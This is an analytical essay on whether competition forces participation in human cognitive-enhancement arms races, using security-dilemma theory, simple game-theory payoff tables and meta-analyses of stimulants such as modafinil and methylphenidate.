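# Arms races in human cognitive enhancement: does competition force everyone to take part?

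## What does the argument say?

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention meant to improve a healthy person's memory, attention, alertness, learning or reasoning. Since at least the early 2000s, some strategists and ethicists have argued that it can lead to an arms race, in which once one state, firm or person enhances, the others must follow or fall behind. Versions of the argument appear in defence planning papers, bioethics journals and press coverage of parents who choose among embryos. Among people who accept the argument, some want more research funding, others want international rules, and a few think rules would fail.

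### Drugs, devices and genes

In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) use the term "enhancement" more widely. They put schooling, coffee, email and even the peer-reviewed journal on the same spectrum as drugs, implants and genetic engineering, because all of them extend what minds can do. They add that the conventional means provoke little controversy. The moral dispute is over drugs, implants and genetic engineering, and the argument about competition is mostly about those too. These three differ in how fast they act, whether a user can undo them and whether children inherit the result.

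Drugs are the fastest form of enhancement. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin), a treatment for attention-deficit disorder, act within hours and wear off within about a day, and their effect is not inherited. They could still do lasting harm, though. *Augmentation of Brain Function*, an editorial introducing a collection of papers, reports a warning from the reviewers Urban and Gao that these drugs could interfere with brain development in young users.

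Brain stimulation devices send electric current, magnetic pulses or ultrasound into the brain from outside the skull. A brain-computer interface (BCI), worn or implanted, records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a machine. Stimulation can act within a session, while an implant needs surgery and then a period of training. A user can take off a headset, but removing an implant means another operation. The same editorial describes an argument by Davis and Koningsbruggen that even "non-invasive" stimulation may cause lasting changes beyond the intended ones. Children do not inherit the effects of either technology. Violante and Okyere (2024), in *Can neurotechnology revolutionize cognitive enhancement?*, ask how large a gain would justify brain surgery on a healthy person, and conclude that methods without surgery are more desirable.

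Genetic methods are slow and permanent. Embryo selection means using genetic tests to choose which IVF embryo to implant. For intelligence, the test would give a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that can pass to descendants. With either method, the state or the parents wait about twenty years for an adult, and nobody can reverse the choice. A selected embryo carries only variants that its parents already had, and the person it becomes passes on a random half of their genome to each child.

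Companies already sell embryo selection by polygenic score (Live Science, 2026). In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Gene editing for intelligence is further off. In *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy*, Prince (2026) finds no empirical evidence that it works in humans.

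These differences affect how fast any race moves. An army can copy a rival's pill as soon as it can buy it, but a government that learns of a rival's embryo programme has two decades to watch and change its mind before the children grow up.

### What counts as a race

In an enhancement race, two or more rivals each speed up their enhancement programmes because of what they believe the others are doing. In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race by this kind of reciprocal interaction, so not every build-up qualifies. The United States, for instance, enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s apparently without reference to any other power. Huntington also rejected the idea of a "general" race among many states, because either the states are not reacting to one another or the supposed race is a sum of separate two-sided quarrels. Anyone who claims that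 the whole world is racing to enhance therefore needs evidence that particular pairs of rivals are reacting to each other.

The useful test for an arms race is whether a programme would have been smaller or slower if its sponsors had believed that the rival had none. Because the test depends on what the sponsors believe, a state can be racing against a programme that does not exist. Rivalry alone does not make a race, since two governments can be bitter rivals and both ignore enhancement. Similar programmes can also have other causes. Laboratories in hostile countries can work on the same implant because the same scientific advance made it possible, or because both countries have paralysed patients. An army can issue stimulants because its pilots are tired, as they would be whatever the enemy's pilots were taking.

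The test is hard to apply. Colin Gray, a strategist whose 1971 definition of "arms race" was widely used, concluded after 25 years of work in the field that nobody could define the term usefully. War on the Rocks cites his conclusion in arguing that an arms race is hard to distinguish from every military's routine replacement of old equipment. The same problem will arise with enhancement wherever budgets rise and nobody has recorded why.

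### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Premise 1: Enhancement gives those who use it an advantage over rivals who do not.
- Premise 2: Rivals will notice the enhancement, or suspect it.
- Premise 3: Rivals cannot tolerate falling behind.
- Premise 4: Nobody can trust an agreement to hold back.
- Conclusion: Therefore all take part.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, but some definitions of enhancement settle it without evidence. According to *Pioneering neurohackers*, a study based on interviews with people who experiment with neurotechnology, common definitions of human enhancement centre on individual competitive advantage. If a drug counts as an enhancement only when it puts its user ahead, premise 1 is true by definition, whether or not modafinil works. The definition above therefore uses the words "meant to raise", which leave open whether any enhancement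 works.

The advantage in premise 1 is relative, which makes it a positional good in the sense used by the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, meaning something whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others have. *Priority and Position* points out that smaller shares of such a good gain value only if the larger ones shrink. Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976 for a slightly different idea. As Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs it, Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Masters and leadership jobs. His great worry was waste, as when more people compete for the same few top jobs and each must study longer for a post that once required less. Mental ability clearly isn't purely positional, since a surgeon who can concentrate for longer makes fewer mistakes whatever other surgeons take. If it were, universal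 enhancement would leave everyone where they began, minus the cost and the side effects. The more a method is worth regardless of what others have, the more its spread looks like ordinary adoption of a useful technology, and the less a race is needed to explain it.

Premises 2 to 4 draw on the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make rivals feel less safe and respond in kind. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traces it to the absence of any authority above the competing groups. Each group gathers power to escape the power of others, which makes its neighbours feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. This can happen even if no group wants conquest. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the Royal Navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping,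 but any such fleet threatened every other country with a coast, colonies or sea trade.

Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how premise 4 can be assumed without argument. Its author compared three possibilities for a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain alone builds, Russia alone builds, or both build. On that comparison, Britain should build, but he left out the case in which neither country builds.

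Official planners have endorsed nearly every premise. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a British defence think tank and its German counterpart described enhanced ability as a source of power throughout history, and wrote that potential adversaries were already developing augmentation. Countries that abstain risk "surrendering influence, prosperity and security" to those that do not. The planners doubted that states would reliably observe an agreed legal framework, and they called human augmentation "inevitable". (Their term covers physical as well as mental improvement, and the document is not official policy in either country.)

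Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless enhancement is the only adequate response to an enhanced rival. A state might respond to sharper enemy analysts by hiring more analysts, buying better software or finding ways to jam the enemy's implants. The British and German planners acknowledge that protection against augmentation threats may not involve augmentation.

### McIntosh's version

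McIntosh (2010), a political scientist at Slippery Rock University, makes the argument in a full-length academic paper, *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*. McIntosh discusses technologies ranging from nanotechnology to genetics and identifies three pressures to adopt them.

The military pressure comes from fear of surprise. McIntosh's evidence for it is largely from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had a programme to keep soldiers mentally effective for at least 96 hours without sleep, and perhaps for more than 168. The economic pressure works on firms and families. A drug company that declined to sell a profitable enhancer would fall behind one that sold it, and parents who chose not to alter their children's genes might see those children outcompeted. Countries could also profit by hosting what others forbid, much as tax havens do. The hedonic pressure comes from the pleasure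 of surpassing one's limits. McIntosh recalls that LSD passed from classified research into general use because people found their own purposes for it.

Pleasure, however, would spread enhancement even if nobody competed. McIntosh therefore makes a better case that these technologies will spread than that states will race for them, and his paper tends not to distinguish the two.

The paper borrows its theory of the race from three political scientists. Herz claimed that arming in self-defence can leave a state less secure, and Jervis described the spiral of mistrust that results. Charles Glaser added that the dilemma is worse when states cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities and when small changes leave them vulnerable. The paper then applies this theory to groups that can modify themselves. Each group, unsure what the others intend, "would have reason to act as if the worst might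 happen". Some might prefer to select for empathy or against aggression, but the paper compares the aggressive to wolves, who rule in a world of sheep and will not volunteer to become sheep.

McIntosh never applies Glaser's conditions to an actual enhancement, for example by asking whether a wakefulness drug would help an attacker more than a defender, or how much a small lead in memory or attention would matter. Jervis devoted much of his article to when states cooperate, but almost none of that appears in the argument about enhancement.

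McIntosh concludes that regulation is "virtually certain" to fail. He thinks a global regime would be hard to verify and enforce. He expects biotechnology to spread from a few large centres to hobbyists and home laboratories, as computing did, and he points to the American war on drugs as a sign that bans push use underground. Countries also disagree about what counts as harm or improvement. On human cloning, a related field, a 2004 survey of thirty countries found no two with the same rules.

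These are good reasons to expect leaks and black markets, but weaker reasons to expect every capable government to start a programme. McIntosh himself credits the superpowers with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He replies that the newer technologies will be harder for states to control, which is plausible for a pill but less so for a national embryo selection scheme, which needs clinics, staff and patients. Al-Rodhan (2015) is less fatalistic. In *Brain Gain*, he also thinks that cognitive enhancement could widen the gap between states and set off a race, and he concludes from this that regulation will be critical.

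### Prediction, advice and excuse

McIntosh mainly predicts that the pressures will lead to arms races. This kind of prediction is fairly simple to check. If a state that could adopt enhancement holds back for years while a rival goes ahead, the claim that everyone must take part is false, even if many other states join in.

Other writers use the argument to advise a government. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* (2025), a policy brief from Harvard, urges the United States to treat human augmentation as a defence domain on a par with cyber or space, and warns that "delay is decline". A blog post from Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (2021) likewise promised an advantage over those who "cannot or will not" use the technology. Such advice can be good or bad whether or not the prediction is true, because a useful drug may be worth issuing without a race and a useless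 one wastes money even during a race. The Harvard brief also recommends that allies agree on red lines, including a ban on inheritable gene edits, backed by sanctions and export controls, and that talks with adversaries about restraint eventually follow. These recommendations make sense only if premise 4 is at least partly wrong.

The argument can also serve as an excuse for doing what one would otherwise reject. The British and German planners wrote that the imperative to augment may come from national interest and not from "any explicit ethical argument", and that neither ethicists nor public opinion were likely to decide the matter. The campaign group Drone Wars, in *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), took this to mean that military development would not wait for public agreement or ethical debate. The criticism is a little one-sided, since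 the planners also wanted governments to protect their countries' values and to head off an arms race through early dialogue. Still, the argument needs far more support as an excuse than as advice. Governments often have a reason to join a race, but to be excused for joining, they have to show that holding back was not a real option.

### Who is competing

McIntosh applies his argument to states, firms and individuals, and Herz also had people and groups in mind, not only states. The premises do not hold equally well for all of them. Premise 4 is strongest between states, because no authority stands above them to enforce a promise. Firms, universities and sports leagues compete under laws, and someone can inspect and punish them. Individuals' own governments, employers and examiners can do the same to them.

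Individuals, on the other hand, face indirect pressure to enhance, which comes from competing with enhanced people, without any order or threat. Prince describes the concern that people may want enhancement merely to avoid falling behind in an unequal economy, and Live Science raises the prospect of a "genetic arms race" among parents.

Each level requires different evidence. For states, the evidence comes from budgets, archives and intelligence assessments, and there are few cases. For institutions, it comes from orders, contracts and rules. For individuals, researchers can run surveys and experiments on large numbers of people, but they have to ask about motive as well as use. Prince cites samples in which 2% to 45.6% of healthy people used enhancers, and even the highest figure is compatible with every user taking the drugs for private reasons. Evidence also does not transfer easily between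 levels, so a finding that students take Ritalin because their classmates do would be poor evidence about defence ministries.

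## When does one state's programme give a rival reason to follow?

A state has reason to follow a rival when being left behind would be worse for it than running its own programme. A simple game helps to check when this is true. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to enhance or hold back without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The prisoner's dilemma

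Suppose that a lead is worth *b* to the leader and costs the laggard the same *b*, so that the advantage is purely positional. Enhancing costs *c*, which covers the money, the side effects and any moral objection the government takes seriously. If both states enhance, neither leads and both have paid. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, the payoffs are these, with A's first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B enhances |
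|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A enhances | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by enhancing and 0 by holding back. If B enhances, A gets −2 by enhancing and −5 by holding back. So A does better by 3 if it enhances, whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both enhance and both get −2, though both would have got 0 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *b* is larger than *c*.

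The two states in this table end up poorer, but not less safe. Glaser (1997) makes the same point about arms in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. A rival's response can cancel the security a state gained from its own build-up, but that doesn't explain why the state would end up less secure than it was at the start. For enhancement to leave both sides less safe, it would need to have some further effect, such as making surprise attacks easier.

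The prisoner's dilemma is also an odd model of a race. In it, A would enhance even if its spies proved that B had no programme, because a lone lead is worth having. By Huntington's test, A isn't reacting to B, so its government can't say that B's programme changed its mind.

The dilemma also doesn't have to end with both sides enhancing. Jervis points out that defecting is the only rational choice if the states play once, but not if they play indefinitely, and real programmes depend on yearly budgets, so states face the choice repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back for as long as the other does, and enhances for good once the other has enhanced. A state that enhances first then gets 3 in the first year and −2 in every year after that, while restraint brings 0 a year. A state is therefore better off holding back if it values next year's payoff at more than 60% of this year's. For this to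 work, each state has to find out what the other did last year.

### The assurance game

A state that has no wish to attack or coerce anyone may gain less from a sharper officer corps than the programme costs, although it would still suffer if a hostile neighbour had one. Jervis illustrates situations like this with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, which they all prefer, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter wants to stay as long as he trusts the rest to stay too.

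In the enhancement version, which is an assurance game, a lone lead is worth *a*, lagging costs *l*, and the cost of the programme lies between them. With *a* = 1, *c* = 2 and *l* = 5:

| | B holds back | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| A enhances | −1, −5 | −2, −2 |

A now prefers to match B, holding back if B holds back and enhancing if B enhances. Both states holding back is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its choice alone, and so is both states enhancing.

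A doesn't know which of these it is heading for, so it has to act on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B has a programme. If A enhances, it pays *c* for certain and collects *a* only if B has no programme, so it can expect (1 − *p*)*a* − *c*. If A holds back, it can expect −*pl*. Enhancing is the better choice when

*p* > (*c* − *a*)/(*l* − *a*).

With these numbers, the threshold is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one in four. It is this low because a needless programme lowers A's payoff by 1, while failing to match a real rival programme lowers it by 3.

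Suspicion can therefore start a race that neither side wants. Suppose neither state has or wants a programme, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has one. Both start programmes, and each gets −2. Each then discovers the other's programme and takes it as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis adds that voicing such suspicions makes things worse, because a state that hears it is distrusted has more reason to expect the other to defect.

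But a slight suspicion isn't enough. Herz's cycle, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, begins because no group can feel entirely secure. In the game, that means only that *p* is above zero. A state that puts the chance of a rival programme at 10% does better to hold back. McIntosh's advice to act as if the worst might happen amounts to setting *p* at 1. Glaser rejects that rule in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, because uncertainty alone is no reason to revise an estimate, and assuming the worst can lead a state to adopt overly provocative policies.

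The threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If the loss from lagging is 3 instead of 5, the threshold rises to one in two. If a lone lead is worth 1.8 instead of 1, it falls to one in sixteen, and when *a* reaches *c*, it falls to zero. Beyond that point A enhances whatever it believes, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Governments can also influence *p* itself. Jervis recommends inspection and breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before much is at stake.

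The two games differ only in whether A would rather enhance alone or have nobody enhance. They are easy to confuse when an analysis leaves out the case in which neither side acts, as the British railway memorandum did, because A ranks the other three outcomes the same way in both tables. Enhancing alone is best, enhancing together comes next, and falling behind is worst.

The answer may also depend on the rival's motives. Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than security. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, even a state that wants only security can acquire prisoner's dilemma preferences when it faces a greedy rival, because expanding at that rival's expense would make it safer. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, treats the rival's motives as a policy question about China and Russia. Deterrence is the usual prescription for a greedy rival, but an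 insecure rival may see the same measures as a threat.

Governments have both underestimated and overestimated their rivals' hostility. Jervis blames Britain for treating Hitler as a man with limited grievances. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson made the opposite error at a 1949 Senate hearing, when he agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. A government that believes only aggressors have reason to fear its implant programme will see any foreign response as a sign of hostile intent.

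### Benefits that do not depend on rank

Both tables leave out everything enhancement might do apart from changing who is ahead. Suppose each programme also brings its own country a benefit of 2, say from fewer accidents and better medical research, and that a further benefit of 1 reaches the other country through published science. Adding these to the prisoner's dilemma gives:

| | B holds back | B enhances |
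|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −4, 5 |
| A enhances | 5, −4 | 1, 1 |

Each state still does better by enhancing, whether or not the other does, but both now prefer a world where both enhance to one where neither does, so "forced" is the wrong word. Countries that adopted electricity would also have fallen behind without it, but few people would say that rivalry forced them to adopt it.

The general condition is that the benefits each country receives when both enhance, here 2 + 1, exceed the cost. But costs can differ between countries, so the same competition can force one country to enhance without forcing the other. Suppose B has strong moral objections, which raise its cost from 2 to 4. If both enhance, B gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get if neither did but better than the −4 it gets by abstaining alone. B is then under pressure to do something it would rather nobody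 did, while A simply benefits from a useful technology.

Benefits that cross borders also reduce what a country loses by holding back. If a rival's programme produced enough freely available science, a country without its own programme could be better off overall.

### Waiting to copy

So far this section has assumed that each state chooses only once. In practice a state can hold back, watch, and start a programme later if its rival turns out to have one. Jervis argues that a state can wait like this when being exploited would do it relatively little harm. If it can survive a period of disadvantage, it doesn't have to start a programme out of fear that its rival will.

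Jervis's example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The two sides disagreed largely about how dangerous it would be to come second. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

That cost depends on how long the follower lags and how much it has to pay to catch up. In the assurance game, a state that lags throughout loses 5. Suppose A can copy B after a fifth of the time during which the lead would matter, and that copying costs 1 instead of 2 because B has already paid for the failed experiments. A loses 1 by lagging and pays 1 to copy, which adds up to 2, the same as enhancing from the start. If B turns out to have no programme, A has spent nothing. Waiting is therefore at least as good as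 moving first, however suspicious A is. If copying costs the full 2, A should still wait unless it thinks a rival programme is more likely than not.

Copying also makes leading less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone lead was worth 5. If copying cuts the lead to a fifth of its length, it is worth only 1, less than the 2 the leader spent. Neither state then wants to go first, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. McIntosh noted that early adopters pay more and that late adopters can undermine their gains, but didn't conclude that a state might sensibly wait.

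Some states can wait more safely than others. According to Jervis, Britain could ignore minor disturbances in Europe after the Napoleonic Wars because the sea gave it time to respond once an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and couldn't take the same risk. Nuclear weapons can now provide some of the protection that the sea gave Britain. Glaser (GW Research, 2012) calls it "a grave mistake" to consider only power, since a nuclear arsenal can deter a much richer and stronger adversary. A state with secure nuclear forces would therefore probably survive if its rival's analysts had better memories for a few years.

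A state that waits still needs scientists who understand the technology, and perhaps a small trial of its own, if it is to copy quickly. A suspicious rival may mistake these preparations for a programme and raise its estimate of *p* above the threshold.

### What makes the dilemma severe

Herz did not explain when the circle of fear would be weak or strong. Jervis took up that question, asking why, if anarchy is so dangerous, "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer lies in the payoffs and beliefs described above. The rest concerns military technology, specifically whether others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones and whether attack has the advantage over defence.

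A state can become safer without alarming anyone if it protects itself with something useless for attack. Jervis's examples include fortifications and Russia's choice of a railway gauge wider than its neighbours', which made it harder for any army to invade by rail. Most cases are less clear. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary John Simon replied that practical people can still recognise what lies well to either side of a blurred boundary.

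How a race develops depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, a state can offset a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own. If each response is half the size of the one before, a build-up of 8 draws a response of 4, then 2, then 1, and the race dies out. When attack has the advantage, a state needs a larger build-up than its rival's to offset it. If each response has to be 1.5 times the size of the one before, 8 draws 12 and then 18. Attack can also have an advantage in the sense that striking first is better than waiting to be attacked. Leaders who expect whoever strikes first to win quickly can't wait for clear evidence of what a rival is building.

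Jervis combines the two features into four possible worlds. The worst is when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones, and the safest is when defence has the advantage and the difference is plain. Beliefs can matter as much as technology. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the safest world before 1914 if its leaders had understood what trenches and machine guns would do, but they believed that attack had the advantage and acted on that belief. Similarly, a state could start an enhancement programme because it wrongly believes that a rival's drug works.

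Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, presents a formal model in which a greater advantage for attack can sometimes lead to better outcomes. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, makes the more basic objection that great powers are always under the security dilemma, which almost invariably makes them compete. If that is right, favourable technology offers less hope of restraint than Jervis thought. But Rosato's great powers compete for the means to security, and there are many such means, so a state could compete hard in submarines and satellites while ignoring cognitive enhancement.

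Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that arming is a state's best policy when its situation requires a build-up, even if the build-up provokes a war, but that an unnecessary build-up makes the state less secure. The existence of a race therefore doesn't show that the states in it were right to join.

### Drugs, implants and embryos

Whether a rival has reason to follow a state's enhancement programme depends on whether it can tell a defensive programme from an offensive one, and whether the first state to adopt gains much before others catch up.

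Drugs do badly on the first test. The same pill can keep a sentry or a raiding party awake, and a rival that discovers a warehouse of pills learns little about who will take them. Drugs look much safer on the second test, because a state that has supplies can issue them almost at once. A short lead would matter mainly in a war lasting only days. A worried government can protect itself fairly cheaply by testing a drug and stockpiling it without issuing it.

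Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are harder to judge because their effect depends so much on who uses them. *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (Favaro and Schwarz, 2022) describes how a president's military advisers, missile crews or officers watching for an incoming attack might use one. An American land-based missile can already be launched within five minutes of the president's decision. Favaro and Schwarz worry that BCIs would shorten this further and leave less time to notice a false alarm. A rival that learned of such a system might reasonably fear a first strike. Wearable biosensors, by contrast, could detect exhaustion in missile crews, some of whom have reported hallucinations during long alerts. The sensors would make accidents less likely without threatening anyone.

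Favaro and Schwarz also say that a race is "perhaps inevitable" if human enhancement is the missing link between soldiers and machines. However, their scenarios are hypothetical, and they warn against hype about how close the technology is. The first-mover advantage is also uncertain, because saving a few seconds matters most when a first strike can destroy the other side's missiles. Jervis pointed out that missile submarines largely remove this danger, since one side's submarine missiles can't easily destroy the other's. A state that fears a rival's faster launch crews might therefore do better to buy submarines than implants. Where a BCI gives an advantage outside nuclear war, copying it would take longer than copying a drug, because users need training and perhaps surgery.

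With genetic selection, nobody could tell whether a programme was meant for offence or defence. The children might become surgeons, weapons designers or neither, and the government that paid for the programme wouldn't know which. The first mover's advantage depends on whether its rival copies the programme while it is still unproven or waits for evidence that it works. Suppose careers last forty years and every birth in the leading country goes through the programme. A rival that starts five years later will never be behind by more than five age groups out of forty, but it will have to start before anyone knows whether the selected children turn out any cleverer as adults. If it waits twenty years to find out, it could fall behind by twenty age groups, or half the workforce. The gap would be smaller in a real programme, since most parents don't use IVF.

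None of the three technologies passes the first test as clearly as a fortress does, so states risk misreading a rival that pursues any of them. The results of the second test are more encouraging, especially for drugs. For implants and embryos, the result depends largely on how soon a state notices its rival's programme.

### A model with a budget

*Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement* (Klerx, 2025), published in a volume from Austria's National Defence Academy, presents a more elaborate game in which two major powers compete in artificial intelligence (AI) and human enhancement. In each period, each power has a budget of 1 and puts a share *x* into AI and a share *y* into enhancement, where *x* + *y* can't exceed 1. This spending raises its AI level by *f*(*x*) and its enhancement level by *g*(*y*), and the gains carry over to later periods.

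At the end, a power is rewarded if it leads by more than a set threshold. For power A in the one-period version, the payoff is

*U* = α · 1(AI lead > Δ₁) + β · 1(HE lead > Δ₂) − *C*(*x*, *y*).

Here α and β are the values of dominance in AI and in enhancement, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the thresholds, and *C* is the cost to A of its own spending. Each 1(…) equals 1 if A's lead exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a lead just short of the threshold is worth nothing. In a multi-period version, the powers can also receive smaller payoffs along the way, with later ones discounted.

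Klerx then lists four kinds of equilibrium that might apply. In a Nash equilibrium, neither power can gain by changing its strategy alone. A subgame perfect equilibrium extends this condition to every later stage of the game, and a Markov perfect equilibrium also makes each power's choice depend only on current technology levels. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one power commits first and the other responds. Klerx suggests that the powers might randomise between AI and enhancement, or that both might invest heavily in whichever is more valuable.

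But Klerx doesn't solve for any of these equilibria. That would require specific forms for *f*, *g* and *C*, and values or ranges for the thresholds and the rewards. The model usefully lists what a fuller analysis would need, including secrecy, alliances and the possibility that AI speeds up enhancement research. It can't show that two powers would race, or that either would be right to. Klerx also writes that mutual fear may produce over-investment and a "prisoner's dilemma" dynamic, but this claim isn't derived from the model.

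The payoff formula actually points to a different game. A gains if it dominates, but loses nothing if B does. Take a simple case with enhancement only, in which each power spends either nothing or its whole budget. Let dominance be worth 5 and the full budget cost 2, as before, and let a power dominate only if it spends and its rival doesn't:

| | B holds back | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
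| A enhances | 3, 0 | −2, −2 |

If B enhances, A now does better to stay out, since 0 is more than −2. In the two equilibria without randomising, one power enhances and the other doesn't, so competition doesn't make both take part. The formula leaves out the fear of falling behind, on which the whole argument depends. Adding a loss of 5 for the power that falls behind restores the prisoner's dilemma.

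Klerx allows the powers to spend less than their full budgets, but notes that arms-race models typically assume they spend everything. Under that assumption, a state can only choose how to divide its money between AI and enhancement, so the model can't be used to study whether the state has to compete at all.

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) solves a model in which two equal states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender. Both states build at first if conquest is valuable enough, arms are cheap enough and the states are patient. They stop once neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. If an attacker needs three times as many arms, they stop at one unit each. If it needs twice as many, they stop at two, and if it needs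 1.1 times as many, they stop at eleven. They go on building for ever only if equal numbers are enough for victory.

The states in Fearon's model join the race, but they usually reach a point where they have reason to stop. That point comes sooner when defence is strong and when a state can build little before its rival notices. The model suits things that accumulate, such as trained implant users or age groups of selected children, better than drugs that wear off within a day. It assumes that a large enough lead lets one state conquer another. If a lead in memory or attention could never do that by itself, neither state would have a reason to start building one.

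## How much advantage could enhancement give a state?

The games in the previous section used invented payoffs. A real state's payoffs depend on how much better its people would think, how many of them would benefit and how long the benefit would last. Researchers have measured the effects of drugs fairly well and can calculate the likely gain from embryo selection, but they have very little evidence about brain-computer interfaces.

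### Drugs in rested people

Drug studies use different tests, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale, the standardised mean difference. This is the average score on the drug minus the average score on placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who had not lost sleep. The typical participant was in their mid-twenties, took a single dose and sat laboratory tests about two hours later.

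| Drug | Studies | Overall effect (95% confidence interval) | Abilities with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating items held in memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; inhibitory control, 0.27 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

An effect of 0.21 would move someone at the median to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.12 to about the 55th. Roberts and colleagues treated 0.2 as the smallest effect of interest, and modafinil's overall effect was statistically smaller than that.

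They also concluded that dextroamphetamine doesn't work and that researchers can probably stop studying it as an enhancer. That seems too strong. The drug's average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but results varied so much between trials that the true effect could be anything from a slight harm to a nearly moderate benefit. *Enhancement stimulants* does support their scepticism. It reports a separate double-blind trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, which was large enough to detect medium effects but found none on any of its many measures, including memory, creativity and executive functions (the skills used to plan and control behaviour).

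The true averages could be lower than those in the table, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data from 22 published papers, many of which reported no effect. The true averages could also be higher if the tests were too easy. Two reviewers of modafinil research argued in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015) that healthy people do so well on simple tests without a drug that there is little room for improvement. Once the reviewers allowed for this, modafinil's benefits looked much stronger. When a study reported several versions of a task, Roberts and colleagues used the hardest, which should have reduced the problem without removing it.

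Cognitive enhancement drugs have cheap alternatives. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with sleep, physical exercise and computer training, and found the drugs no more effective. A government worried about a rival's use of these drugs could therefore get much the same benefit by scheduling shifts to allow more sleep and providing a gym.

### Hard problems

The work of analysts and planners rarely resembles a reaction-time test. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task closer to that work, the knapsack problem. Each participant saw a set of items with different weights and values and had to choose the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. Planning a delivery route is hard in a similar way, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as the problem gets larger. Participants found the best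 answer only about half the time, which left room for scores to improve.

Forty adults aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or placebo in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they were getting. At each session they attempted eight problems twice.

The drugs did not significantly change people's chance of finding the best answer, but they slightly lowered the value of the answers people submitted. People on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine worked much harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with placebo. With all three drugs, each move people made added less value. Their first full attempt at a solution was more random, and they seemed to search less systematically.

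People whose moves were better than average on placebo tended to make worse than average moves on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's quality of effort on placebo and on the drug was −0.55 for modafinil and −0.43 for methylphenidate. If luck alone had separated the good performers from the bad, the correlation would have been around zero.

A government would presumably give an enhancer to its best strategists first, but in this experiment the best performers declined the most. The experiment isn't conclusive, because it tested only forty people on single doses at the high end of the clinical range, and people who take a drug regularly might learn to work with it. But Bowman and colleagues could not use standard cognitive tests to predict who would do better or worse on a drug, so an agency that wanted to use these drugs would have to test them on each employee doing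 their actual work.

### Drugs in tired people

The case for stimulants is stronger when people haven't slept. Roberts and colleagues describe an earlier review by Repantis and colleagues, in which modafinil improved only attention in rested people but had larger effects on wakefulness, memory and executive function in people who had lost sleep. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* describes a similar pattern for amphetamines, methylphenidate and caffeine, and suggests that memory may improve indirectly, because people are more alert.

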